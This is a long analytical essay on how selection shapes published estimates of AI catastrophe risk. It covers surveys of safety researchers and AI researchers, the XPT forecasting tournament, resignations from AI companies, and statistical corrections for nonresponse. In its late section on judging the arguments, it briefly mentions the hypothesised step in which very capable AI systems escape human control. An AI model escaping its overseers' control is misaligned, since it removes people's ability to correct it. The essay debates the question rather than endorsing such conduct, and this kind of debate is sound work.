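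There is a further hint of this in the survey data. On the second question, the 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI gave a mean estimate of 28%, while the 17 who left their employer blank gave a mean of 45%. Some of those 17 may have worked at MIRI, where the five people who identified themselves averaged 80%. But five or six of the 17 would have to be MIRI staff to explain the whole difference, which would mean that about 60% of the people invited from MIRI replied, compared with about a third of everyone else. So either MIRI staff were much keener to answer, or people with high estimates were more reluctant to say where they worked.

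Aird was still not convinced that fear of seeming extreme explained the results. If it did, anonymous surveys in general should produce higher figures than public statements, and three earlier anonymous surveys had not done so. One of them, sent to a similar group only months before, had 75 respondents. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10%, compared with Bensinger's 30%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse.

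One of the researchers who ran that survey attributed the gap to differences in the questions, chance, and Bensinger's connection with MIRI. One of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Bensinger pointed to the earlier survey's answer format, which offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90% and might have made low answers seem normal.

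The two surveys are weak evidence that people understate their estimates in public, and better evidence that two anonymous polls of nearly the same community can produce results that differ threefold.

The reaction to high estimates gives people a clearer reason to keep quiet. When Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, published his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, Axios reported that many commentators treated it as a communications blunder or as fear marketing because the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But as Aird pointed out in 2020, people who work on existential risk mostly talk to others who take it seriously, and a high number may make that audience feel vindicated. The pressure to lower an estimate is probably strongest in academia and policy, and weakest among people who work on existential risk.

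### Do arguments escape selection?

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues that readers who distrust the numbers can't avoid the bias by looking at the arguments instead. He says a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is very dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into the case against.

Sempere quotes a colleague who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded person who reads everything available will find the defence more thorough. Similarly, someone who hears the argument for AI risk and thinks the risk is one in a million will go and work on something else. Their objection will probably be weak, and specialists will have a good answer to it, but it might have become much stronger if they had been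 forced to spend years on it. The colleague adds that this imbalance doesn't make the argument for AI risk wrong, because defenders of evolution once had a similar advantage over creationists.

Sempere puts his own probability of catastrophe at around 10%, so he is objecting to near-certainty. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates, and he also suspects this is partly because leaders of the AI safety community there treat high estimates as the rational ones.

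Bensinger replied that critics of AI risk may have put in more effort overall, but that it was shallower, the kind needed to win an argument at the office or write a newspaper column. He also argued that an imbalance of effort no longer matters much, because few important arguments remain undiscovered after decades of debate.

A simple model shows when he would be right. It assumes that both sides have the same number of good arguments to find, and that the worried side always puts in ten times as much effort. The share of its arguments a side finds after effort E is 1 − e^(−E), so each new argument takes more effort to find than the last.

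| Effort against : for | Share of arguments against that people find | Share of arguments for that people find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 : 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 : 10 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3 : 30 | 95% | nearly 100% |

Early in a debate, a reader would see more than six arguments for high risk for every one against, even though the two sides are equally strong. Late in the debate, the imbalance almost disappears. So the disagreement is about how far along the debate is. Bensinger places it late, near the bottom row. Sempere gives a reason to place it earlier. Many of the original arguments date from the 2000s and were about AI systems quite unlike today's, and he isn't sure which of them still apply. If few do, much of the search for arguments has to start again. Bensinger thinks the change in AI systems made things worse, because developers understand so little of what happens inside modern ones.

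Bensinger also argued that selection usually means a reader only has to spend a few more minutes looking for the other side's case. That requires someone to have written the case down, and Sempere complains that the people best placed to write it never did.

Sempere then pointed out that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, and that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying someone to argue the opposite. Bensinger cited a list he had published of reasons to be less worried, but a commenter answered that one such post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger also said that MIRI's founders had wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that Yudkowsky changed his mind after a few years, and that its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving when he found its outlook too gloomy. This history is good evidence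 that MIRI didn't adopt its pessimism for money. It doesn't answer Sempere's point about the field as a whole, which would hold even if everyone in it were honest.

Bensinger thinks the most important selection effect favours low estimates. Machine-learning researchers are the experts most people would trust, they greatly outnumber AI safety researchers, and their money and reputations depend on AI not being frightening. Some critics of AI risk also have large audiences and a financial stake. LeCun founded an AI company, AMI Labs, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who puts the risk at zero, co-founded a venture capital firm. These critics are wealthier substitutes for Sempere's imaginary institute than its name suggests. But large audiences reward quick dismissals as readily as careful ones, so these incentives don't necessarily produce the years of work that Samotsvety's members had in mind.

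Because of both sides' incentives, Sempere now gives weak or fuzzy arguments much less weight, though experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments can still change his mind. Experiments are less prone to this kind of selection because a sceptic can repeat them, but worried people still choose most of the questions that safety experiments test.

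## Which groups are selected for expecting low risk?

AI developers and forecasters probably lean towards low estimates because of who ends up in each group. People who think AI will end in catastrophe have a reason not to build it, so those who do build it may be unusually unworried. Forecasters mostly earn their reputations on questions where expecting little change tends to be right. The evidence on both effects is thin, and selection affects every group that researchers have surveyed so far.

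### Avoiding the work

If fear of AI draws people into safety research, it should also keep some people out of AI development. Those who enter the field then acquire salaries, shares and reputations that depend on AI being welcome. Only the decision to enter is selection, but a survey of AI researchers would also reflect these interests. Kestin and Soares mention that AI researchers may also feel that the problem of controlling AI is solvable. Such a feeling, gained from doing the work, would lower their risk estimates whether or not it is right.

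Even mild avoidance of AI research by people who expect catastrophe could make researchers' median estimate much lower. The log-odds model that fitted the safety leaders can also describe this selection. If a person who gives catastrophe twice the odds is 20% less likely to become an AI researcher, the power, a, is ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about −0.32. The median log-odds are then 0.32σ² lower among researchers than among the people who might have become researchers. The table starts from the researchers' median of 5% and calculates the median for that wider pool, using both of the earlier guesses at how widely opinions vary.

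| Someone with twice the odds is | Median in the wider pool if σ = 1.35 | Median in the wider pool if σ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less likely to enter AI | 9% | 25% |
| just as likely to enter | 5% | 5% |
| 25% more likely to enter | 3% | 0.8% |

The bottom row shows the case Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which people enter AI because they already think it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Both pressures surely exist, and a small difference in their strength would put the wider pool well above or well below the researchers' 5%.

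The most natural test is to compare researchers at companies, who have more money at stake, with those at universities. In the 2023 ESPAI, both groups gave a median of 5%, although industry researchers were less likely to respond. This counts against a large effect of working for a company, but 5% is a popular round number, so two groups can share that median even if their other answers differ a good deal. "Industry" also includes many people who don't work on the most powerful systems. The bigger problem is that both groups had already chosen to work on AI, so the comparison can't detect whatever kept worried people out of the field.

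Testing whether people who expect high risk avoid AI careers would require comparing AI researchers with similar people who chose other careers. Two rough comparisons exist, and neither supports avoidance. Harvard undergraduates who had taken a class on AI were more likely than those who hadn't to call the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the XPT, AI specialists gave a higher median estimate of AI risk than specialists in nuclear or biological risk. But taking one class is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career, and the XPT's AI specialists weren't typical AI researchers.

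### Leaving the work

People worried about AI risk can also leave AI companies after joining them. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave.

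A few departures hardly change the average opinion in a large company, but they can change it a lot in a small team. If ten people whose estimates average 60% leave a hypothetical company of 1,000 that averages 10%, its average drops to 9.5%. If all ten came from a safety team of 50 that averaged 25%, the team's average drops to about 16%. A survey of the team would then find much less concern than the year before, although nobody had changed their mind. This affects ESPAI less, because a researcher who leaves a company stays on the survey's list for as long as they keep publishing at the six venues.

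Public resignations are a poor guide to how many people leave or avoid AI companies because they fear the technology. People who leave in protest have a reason to announce it, while hardly anyone announces that they turned down a job because the product frightened them. People also resign for other reasons. Robinson's reported complaint was about culture, and someone could share it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Some people with high estimates stay. Evan Hubinger published his figure of more than 10% while leading alignment science at Anthropic.

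The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many current employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. This is good evidence against the idea that departures and self-interest have left only optimists at the companies.

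It does not measure average opinion, though. "Many" could be 5% of staff or 50%, and the employees who talk to journalists are self-selected. Someone can also think that a particular model is unsafe to release and still put the chance of extinction at 1%. And some of these people may have become worried after seeing what the unreleased models do. In that case, their concern comes from what they learned at work, which outsiders don't know.

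### How the XPT found its participants

The XPT put one question about AI to several differently selected groups at the same time and in the same format.

| Group | People recruited | Median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in nuclear or biological risk | 24 | 2% |
| Specialists in AI | 32 | 3% |
| Generalists who study existential risk | 15 | 4.75% |

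The groups were small, so some of the difference could be chance. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement looked at the 95% intervals around the medians for extinction from any cause. The top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for the specialists and five times for the generalists. If the intervals for AI are roughly as wide, chance alone would not produce the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI specialists. But such intervals assume that the participants were drawn at random from all superforecasters or all experts, which they weren't.

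The experts were volunteers. A call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000 and included endorsements from William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The organisers also wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks, and asked their contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied. Analysts reviewed their backgrounds and chose 80, including nine climate specialists.

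Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were "in many ways a convenience sample", younger than most people would expect and more closely tied to effective altruism. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

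Karger also said that experts even more worried than those who took part may have stayed away because they felt they had no time for a 50-hour forecasting exercise when they could be trying to prevent the disaster. He was not very concerned about this, because his experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies. That is weak reassurance, since the earlier estimates also came largely from people who had chosen to work on the subject. He also said that three superforecasters refused because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions wouldn't be enjoyable. Adding three very low answers to the 88 superforecasters who gave an estimate would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking, but others may have declined for the same reason without mentioning it. Both kinds of refusal make the two groups look more alike than they are.

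Working on AI seems to account for little of the gap. Nuclear and biological specialists had no career in AI to defend or in AI safety to justify, yet their median estimate of AI risk was about five times the superforecasters'. The AI specialists' median was only one and a half times that of the nuclear and biological specialists. The pattern was similar for nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a ratio of seven. So the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters is about what one would expect for specialists in any danger. Specialists may know more about the danger they study, or they may have taken it up because it already alarmed them. The superforecasters may also give low answers about everything.

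### What the arguing changed

If superforecasters gave low probabilities only because they had never heard the arguments for high risk, hearing them should have raised their forecasts. The tournament was designed to expose them to those arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could win cash prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful.

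Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since a wrong forecast about 2100 wouldn't embarrass anyone for a very long time. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, as one would expect of people who spend their days among colleagues with similar views.

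There are also more ordinary explanations. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Several participants wrote afterwards that they were tired by the time the two sides met, that their teammates' notes were hard to follow, and that a comment thread is a poor place to change anyone's mind. Karger recalled that some exchanges were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing" about something neither understood.

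The follow-up with 22 people was a fairer test, because participants spent 50 to 100 hours on it and Karger thought they understood each other well by the end. The groups still barely converged. They began about 25 percentage points apart, and the most informative short-term question anyone could devise would have been expected to close the gap by only about one point. Ignorance of the arguments therefore probably doesn't explain the low estimates. Most of the difference between the groups existed before they met, and it may not have been specific to AI, since XPT participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

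### Superforecasters as a benchmark

Most superforecasters have no stake in AI and little connection with effective altruism, but they were selected for accuracy on fairly short-run questions in earlier tournaments. Dramatic events rarely happen within a year or two, so a habit of expecting little change would earn a good record on such questions, even for someone with no special insight. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 XPT questions to resolve, a rule that always predicted no change did better than individual superforecasters and experts, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. The habit may be wise, since most predicted disasters never arrive. But selecting for it is a way of selecting for people who expect low risk, and the short-run record can't show whether the habit still works for questions about a technology with no precedent.

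Forecasters picked in other ways give higher figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026. About three points of that came from AI, which is close to the estimate from the XPT's AI specialists. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group to which Nuño Sempere belongs, had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover needn't kill everyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the gap seems too wide for the definitions alone to explain, so being good at forecasting evidently doesn't lead people to a particular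 number. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and Samotsvety's members chose each other, so neither group is more neutral than the superforecasters.

One argument in the superforecasters' favour comes from how the XPT rewarded long-range forecasts. The organisers could not pay participants in 2100, so they asked people to predict the other participants' forecasts and rewarded accuracy. Hadshar reports that the fifth who did this best gave much lower estimates of extinction from AI, 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI specialists. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at judging the future, the low estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, and were no better at predicting experts. Five specialists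 are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

The low figure also depended on a view about timing. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Supposing that it did, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, against 0.225% without that assumption among the same people. Put together, those answers imply about 0.1% in a world without such AI. A superforecaster who came to think it 90% likely by 2070 would then have to say about 0.9%, or four times as much. (Medians don't combine exactly, so this is rough.)

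Timing doesn't fully explain the low estimates, however. The sceptics in the 22-person project thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, but only a 0.1% chance of extinction by then.

### Who was right about AI progress

Four of the resolved questions were about how quickly AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

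| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

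Both groups were too cautious, superforecasters more so. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed them all. They still support the suspicion that superforecasters tend to expect little change. Another test comes in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

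The specialists' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. In climate technology, the specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

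This looks like selection into a field. People take up a technology partly because they expect it to do well, and whether they later seem far-sighted depends on which technology they picked. The evidence for this pattern is weak, since it comes from nine climate specialists and two measures. But it is a reason not to treat the AI specialists' more accurate benchmark forecasts as proof that they also judge the danger better, especially as accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

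### Looking for people with no stake

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, fixes some of the XPT's problems. It launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them roughly every month. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can tell whether a fall in the panel's average concern came from members changing their minds or from worried members no longer answering. Economists and policy specialists also have less at stake in AI than the people who build it. But the institute selected people it regarded as top experts, and those who agree to answer monthly questions about AI presumably think the subject is worth their time.

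Members of the public have made no career choice that depends on AI, so a random sample of them would avoid that kind of selection almost entirely. But they don't seem to have settled opinions to measure, since a change of format and examples greatly shifted one group's answers. Nuclear and biological specialists may be the best available compromise, because they are used to thinking about unlikely disasters and their careers don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Their 2% estimate is the XPT figure hardest to attribute to professional interest, although it comes from at most 24 people, in an expert sample with close ties to effective altruism.

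A commenter on the XPT announcement proposed a better group: academics and doctoral students at American universities who work on unrelated subjects and are as busy as the experts were. The commenter expected even this group to give high estimates, because people who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas. Paying enough for nearly everyone invited to accept would mostly solve this problem.

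## Should estimates of the scale of AI risk be adjusted for selection, and how?

People who take their 25% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from AI safety specialists should probably lower it, since some of the specialists' agreement would exist even if the danger were small. How far to lower it is a judgement call, because nobody has measured the selection effect. Anyone who corrects the figure for AI should also correct the figures for pandemics and nuclear war, which come from specialists too. In the XPT, which asked about AI and nuclear war in the same way, correcting both leaves AI's lead over nuclear war almost unchanged.

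### Why specialists can agree without being right

Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's argument about how unusual claims gain believers. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it weak stop there. The others state their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and so on. Each person perceives an argument's true strength with some random error, so chance partly determines who drops out.

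For example, suppose 1,000 people start, each of five rounds persuades 55% of those who hear it, and only the people persuaded go on to the next. The second round then has 550 listeners, the third 303, the fourth 166 and the fifth 92, and 50 people accept everything. Most of the people who heard all five rounds believe the claim, although only 5% of those who started do. Each sceptic rejected an argument that most of its listeners accepted, so the 50 believers can truthfully reply that every sceptic's objection is unpopular among people who know the subject. If all 1,000 had heard all five rounds, about 950 would have rejected at least one, and these figures would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

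*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that selection would occur even among perfectly rational people who started with the same beliefs and values, as long as they came across different evidence and found a field more worth studying the more they accepted its premises. Philosophers of religion are again the example: 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all the philosophers in the same survey. A commenter objected that, by a theorem of Robert Aumann's, rational people who know each other to be rational should end up agreeing. The reply was that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones, which real researchers don't do.

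### When agreement is evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a specialist's opinion should change someone else's. The odds that the risk is high, after hearing the opinion, are

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing it if the risk is high / chance of hearing it if the risk is low)

Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments, and 50 would find them convincing whether the risk is high or low. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the existence of 50 convinced specialists is no evidence about the risk. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk is high should still think so.

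Good arguments presumably persuade more people when their conclusions are true. Suppose the arguments for high AI risk persuade 20% of readers if the risk is high and 5% if it is low. An outsider's conclusion should then depend on how they came to hear a reader's opinion.

| Who the outsider hears from | Chance of hearing this if the risk is high | Chance of hearing this if the risk is low | The outsider's 10% becomes |
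|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen reader, who found the arguments convincing | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| A randomly chosen reader, who found them unconvincing | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| A safety specialist, who finds them convincing | 100% | 100% | 10% |

People who find the arguments for AI risk unconvincing are less likely to become specialists. The stronger this effect is, the more specialists would agree with the arguments whether the risk is high or low, and the less evidence their agreement provides. The proportion of all readers who are convinced is much more informative. Suppose the arguments would convince 20% of readers if the risk is high and 5% if it is low. Fifty convinced readers would then suggest a high risk if 250 people had read the arguments, but a low risk if 1,000 had. The number of readers who were not persuaded therefore matters more than the number of specialists, but nobody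 has counted them.

In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes, 5%, as those who had thought about them little. The first group is only a rough substitute for a random sample of readers, because its members chose to think about the subject, but they don't seem to have become as worried as the safety leaders.

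Applying the rule again for each new believer would be a mistake. If three randomly chosen readers judged independently and all found the arguments convincing, the outsider's estimate would rise from 10% to 88%. But people in a small field read the same essays and talk to each other. Even in the XPT, participants received a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, according to a comment on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*.

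### Where a belief came from

A common reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. Someone who discounts the opinions of everyone who cares enough to study a subject will end up relying on the people who know least about it.

This is right about whether catastrophe is likely, but it doesn't help a person who believes 25% only because specialists do. If the specialists would have agreed anyway, that person no longer has a reason to believe 25%, and should go back to whatever they would have believed otherwise, which might be 1% or 15%. A correction for selection should therefore move their estimate towards that figure, and never towards zero simply because the specialists chose their field.

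Adjusting for selection also risks correcting twice. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% already takes other people's opinions into account, so someone who discounts it because AI pioneers might be unusual repeats an adjustment he has already made. Also, if audiences routinely halve specialists' figures, specialists who want people to believe 20% have a reason to say 40%.

### Judging the arguments instead

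Once a person understands the arguments for and against AI catastrophe, the number of people who believe them matters much less. A commenter called Raemon told Noosphere89 that for a while they had held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because it was complicated enough that clever people might have persuaded them of something false. Over four years they read critics' replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson, and became more worried because the critics didn't seem to understand the main points.

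But selection also affects which arguments exist, as discussed earlier. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but thought this selection limits how much anyone can learn that way. In the same discussion, 1a3orn went further, arguing that a movement whose early arguments are poor will hear fewer objections to its later ones, because the people who would have raised them have left. 1a3orn compared this to scam emails that are deliberately implausible, so that only gullible people reply and the scammer doesn't waste time on the rest.

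This suggests paying most attention to the steps where most people drop out. For AI catastrophe, one such step was presumably the claim that machines will become extremely capable, and events have supported that claim. XPT participants of every kind underestimated how quickly AI would improve. So the scam comparison is a poor fit for the early part of the case for AI risk. It could still apply to later steps, such as the claim that very capable systems would escape human control, because the people who dropped out early never examined those steps.

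Assessing the arguments is still the best option for someone with the time and ability. However, it won't produce a precise probability, and someone who arrives at 15% this way is also a self-selected reader.

### Using no probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the figures altogether. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by extrapolating from similar events, as car insurers do, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two, because astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and physicists understand what a larger one would do.

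Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are no suitable past events and no theory from which to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. In their view, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution reveal nothing useful about losing control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Forecasters may also have a reason to report higher probabilities. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster unsure whether the chance is tiny or merely small is safer reporting the larger figure.

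Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, and should choose policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, who must therefore answer objections to the high estimates they rely on.

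That standard is reasonable for a government deciding whether to ban the release of a model. It is much less suitable for donors or people choosing a career, because their decisions restrict nobody and underestimating a danger is as bad for them as overestimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, so their argument leaves open how individuals should compare causes. A donor who declines to state a probability and gives everything to other causes is still acting as though the probability were low.

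One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The same reader thought that policies should also have to be helpful if the risk is high. This seems correct, and it makes their test harder to pass, because a policy that does well if the risk is 0.01% may do badly if it is 25%.

The other reader pointed out that the probability depends on what people do about the danger. If humanity were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but people would still need to prepare. Estimates of a problem's scale should therefore be based on what would happen without further effort. For AI that baseline is unclear, because companies work on controlling their systems as an ordinary part of making products. Two specialists with the same view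 of the technology could give 5% and 25% because one expects much more safety work than the other, and correcting for selection would not remove that difference.

### Correcting a survey

Statisticians have several ways of correcting a survey for people who didn't answer. The table applies the simplest ones to the ESPAI finding that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

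| Correction | What it assumes | Share of all invited researchers at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | Non-respondents think like respondents | 38% |
| Reweight by sector, region and gender | Non-respondents think like respondents of the same sector, region and gender | Probably close to 38% |
| Assume k = 1.5 | Worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer | 29% |
| Bounds with no assumptions | Nothing | 6% to 91% |
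| Bounds with k between 1 and 2 | Worried researchers were no less likely to answer, and at most twice as likely | 23% to 38% |

Reweighting is the most common correction and probably the least useful here, because answers to ESPAI hardly differ between academia and industry. It can also fail badly in a good survey. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults and could link all of them, including those who never replied, to official records. Respondents had substantially different jobs and incomes from nonrespondents. Adjusting for many known traits did little to close the gap, and some common forms of reweighting widened it.

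Assuming a value of k is honest as long as the analyst admits it is a guess. This is mainly useful for showing how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion, as with the estimates of k discussed earlier.

Bounds show what each assumption contributes. With no assumptions, the median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the researchers are missing and could all be at either extreme. Assuming that worried researchers were at least as likely to answer lowers the top of the range from 91% to 38%, and assuming that k is at most 2 raises the bottom from 6% to 23%. In the Norwegian data, Dutz and colleagues found that some methods gave ranges that contained the true value but were very wide, while others relied on assumptions that looked harmless and missed the true value by a long way.

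### Modelling who answers

The economist James Heckman devised a correction that treats answering as something to model. It assumes that people's opinions and their willingness to answer both follow normal distributions, with some correlation between them. For a group with response rate r,

average among those who answer = average of the whole group + c × λ(r)

The number c measures how strongly opinion and willingness to answer are correlated. The quantity λ(r) is known, and it rises from 0 when everyone answers to 1.55 when 15% do and 2.06 when 5% do.

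A single survey gives one equation with two unknowns, c and the average of the whole group. If the survey team offers money to a randomly chosen half of the group, both halves have the same true average but different response rates, which gives a second equation. Suppose 5% of the unpaid half answer, with average log-odds of −2.5 (a probability of 7.6%), and 15% of the paid half answer, with average log-odds of −2.7 (6.3%). Then c is 0.2/(2.06 − 1.55), or about 0.39, and the average for the whole group is −2.7 − 0.39 × 1.55, or about −3.3 (3.5%).

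The correction of 0.6 is three times the difference the team observed, so it also triples any chance error in that difference. With 9,000 invitations in each half, and opinions spread as widely as the safety leaders', the true average could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. AI Impacts tested its $50 payment in groups of about 1,000 addresses each. With groups of that size and the same response rates, the result could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

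*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of professors that used Heckman's method to correct for selection. The professors were randomly assigned a chance to win a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, both, or neither, and the number of reminders also varied. Only 1.9% of those who got no incentive and no reminder completed the survey, compared with 4.5% of those who got both incentives and all the reminders. Reminders made much more difference than incentives. With response rates that low, the correction would multiply any difference between the two groups' average answers by about six.

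The random offers also have to affect who answers. A study of voter turnout randomly varied the survey's title, whether it sent a postcard in advance, and whether people could see the cash in the envelope, but none of these had a detectable effect on who answered. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) instead compares people who answered at first with those who answered only after further contact. This method works only if opinion has the same effect on willingness to answer at each contact attempt.

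*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes a method that needs even less, since it uses only data from respondents and ordinary follow-up. ESPAI's organisers send reminders, so if they recorded when they contacted each person and when that person replied, someone could try the method on the existing answers without a new survey.

Payments and reminders can attract different people, however. In Norway, higher payments raised the response rate but made the bias worse, because the extra people who answered were even less like the non-respondents. Dutz and colleagues found signs of two kinds of non-respondent, those who saw the invitation and declined and those who never saw it. One kind was better off in the labour market than respondents, and the other was worse off. A model that allowed for both came closer to the truth than older methods. ESPAI probably has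 both kinds too. Thomas Dietterich read the questions and refused, while about 15,000 people never opened the survey, and there is no reason to assume they all missed it for the same cause.

Studies of other subjects give some idea of how large the bias might be. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applies a similar model to the American National Election Studies. The correlation between willingness to answer and the answers themselves ranged from almost zero to about 0.5. Correcting for it changed the results substantially for a few questions about attitudes and hardly at all for most. For one question with a correlation of about 0.14, the correction shifted the answers only modestly. But at ESPAI's 15% response rate, the same correlation would make the more worried half of researchers about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the other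 half, which is roughly enough that correcting for it would lower the 5% median. A correlation of 0.5 would make them about four times as likely.

### Shrinking towards a prior

None of these methods helps much with the safety leaders' 25%, because there is no list of people who might have joined the field and didn't. A simpler approach is to treat 25% as one piece of evidence and combine it with a starting estimate, or prior. If the prior is the AI researchers' median of 5%, and both figures get equal weight in log-odds, the result is

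(−1.10 − 2.94) / 2 = −2.02

which is a probability of about 12%. This illustrates the method and isn't an estimate of the risk, since the 25% covers catastrophes from any cause and the AI researchers may be a selected group themselves.

The weights should depend on how reliable each figure is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give a formula for this. The weight on the new estimate is

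1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of the prior)²)

The spread of errors is how far estimates of this kind typically are from the truth, and the spread of the prior is how far the truth could plausibly be from the starting estimate. If the two spreads are equal, the specialists' estimate gets a weight of one half and the answer is 12%. If the specialists' errors have twice the spread of the prior, the weight falls to one fifth and the answer is 7%. If their errors have half the spread, the weight is four fifths and the answer is 19%. Nobody knows which is right, because nobody can check how far earlier estimates of AI catastrophe were from the truth, so someone unsure how much to trust the specialists could reasonably end up anywhere from 7% to 19%.

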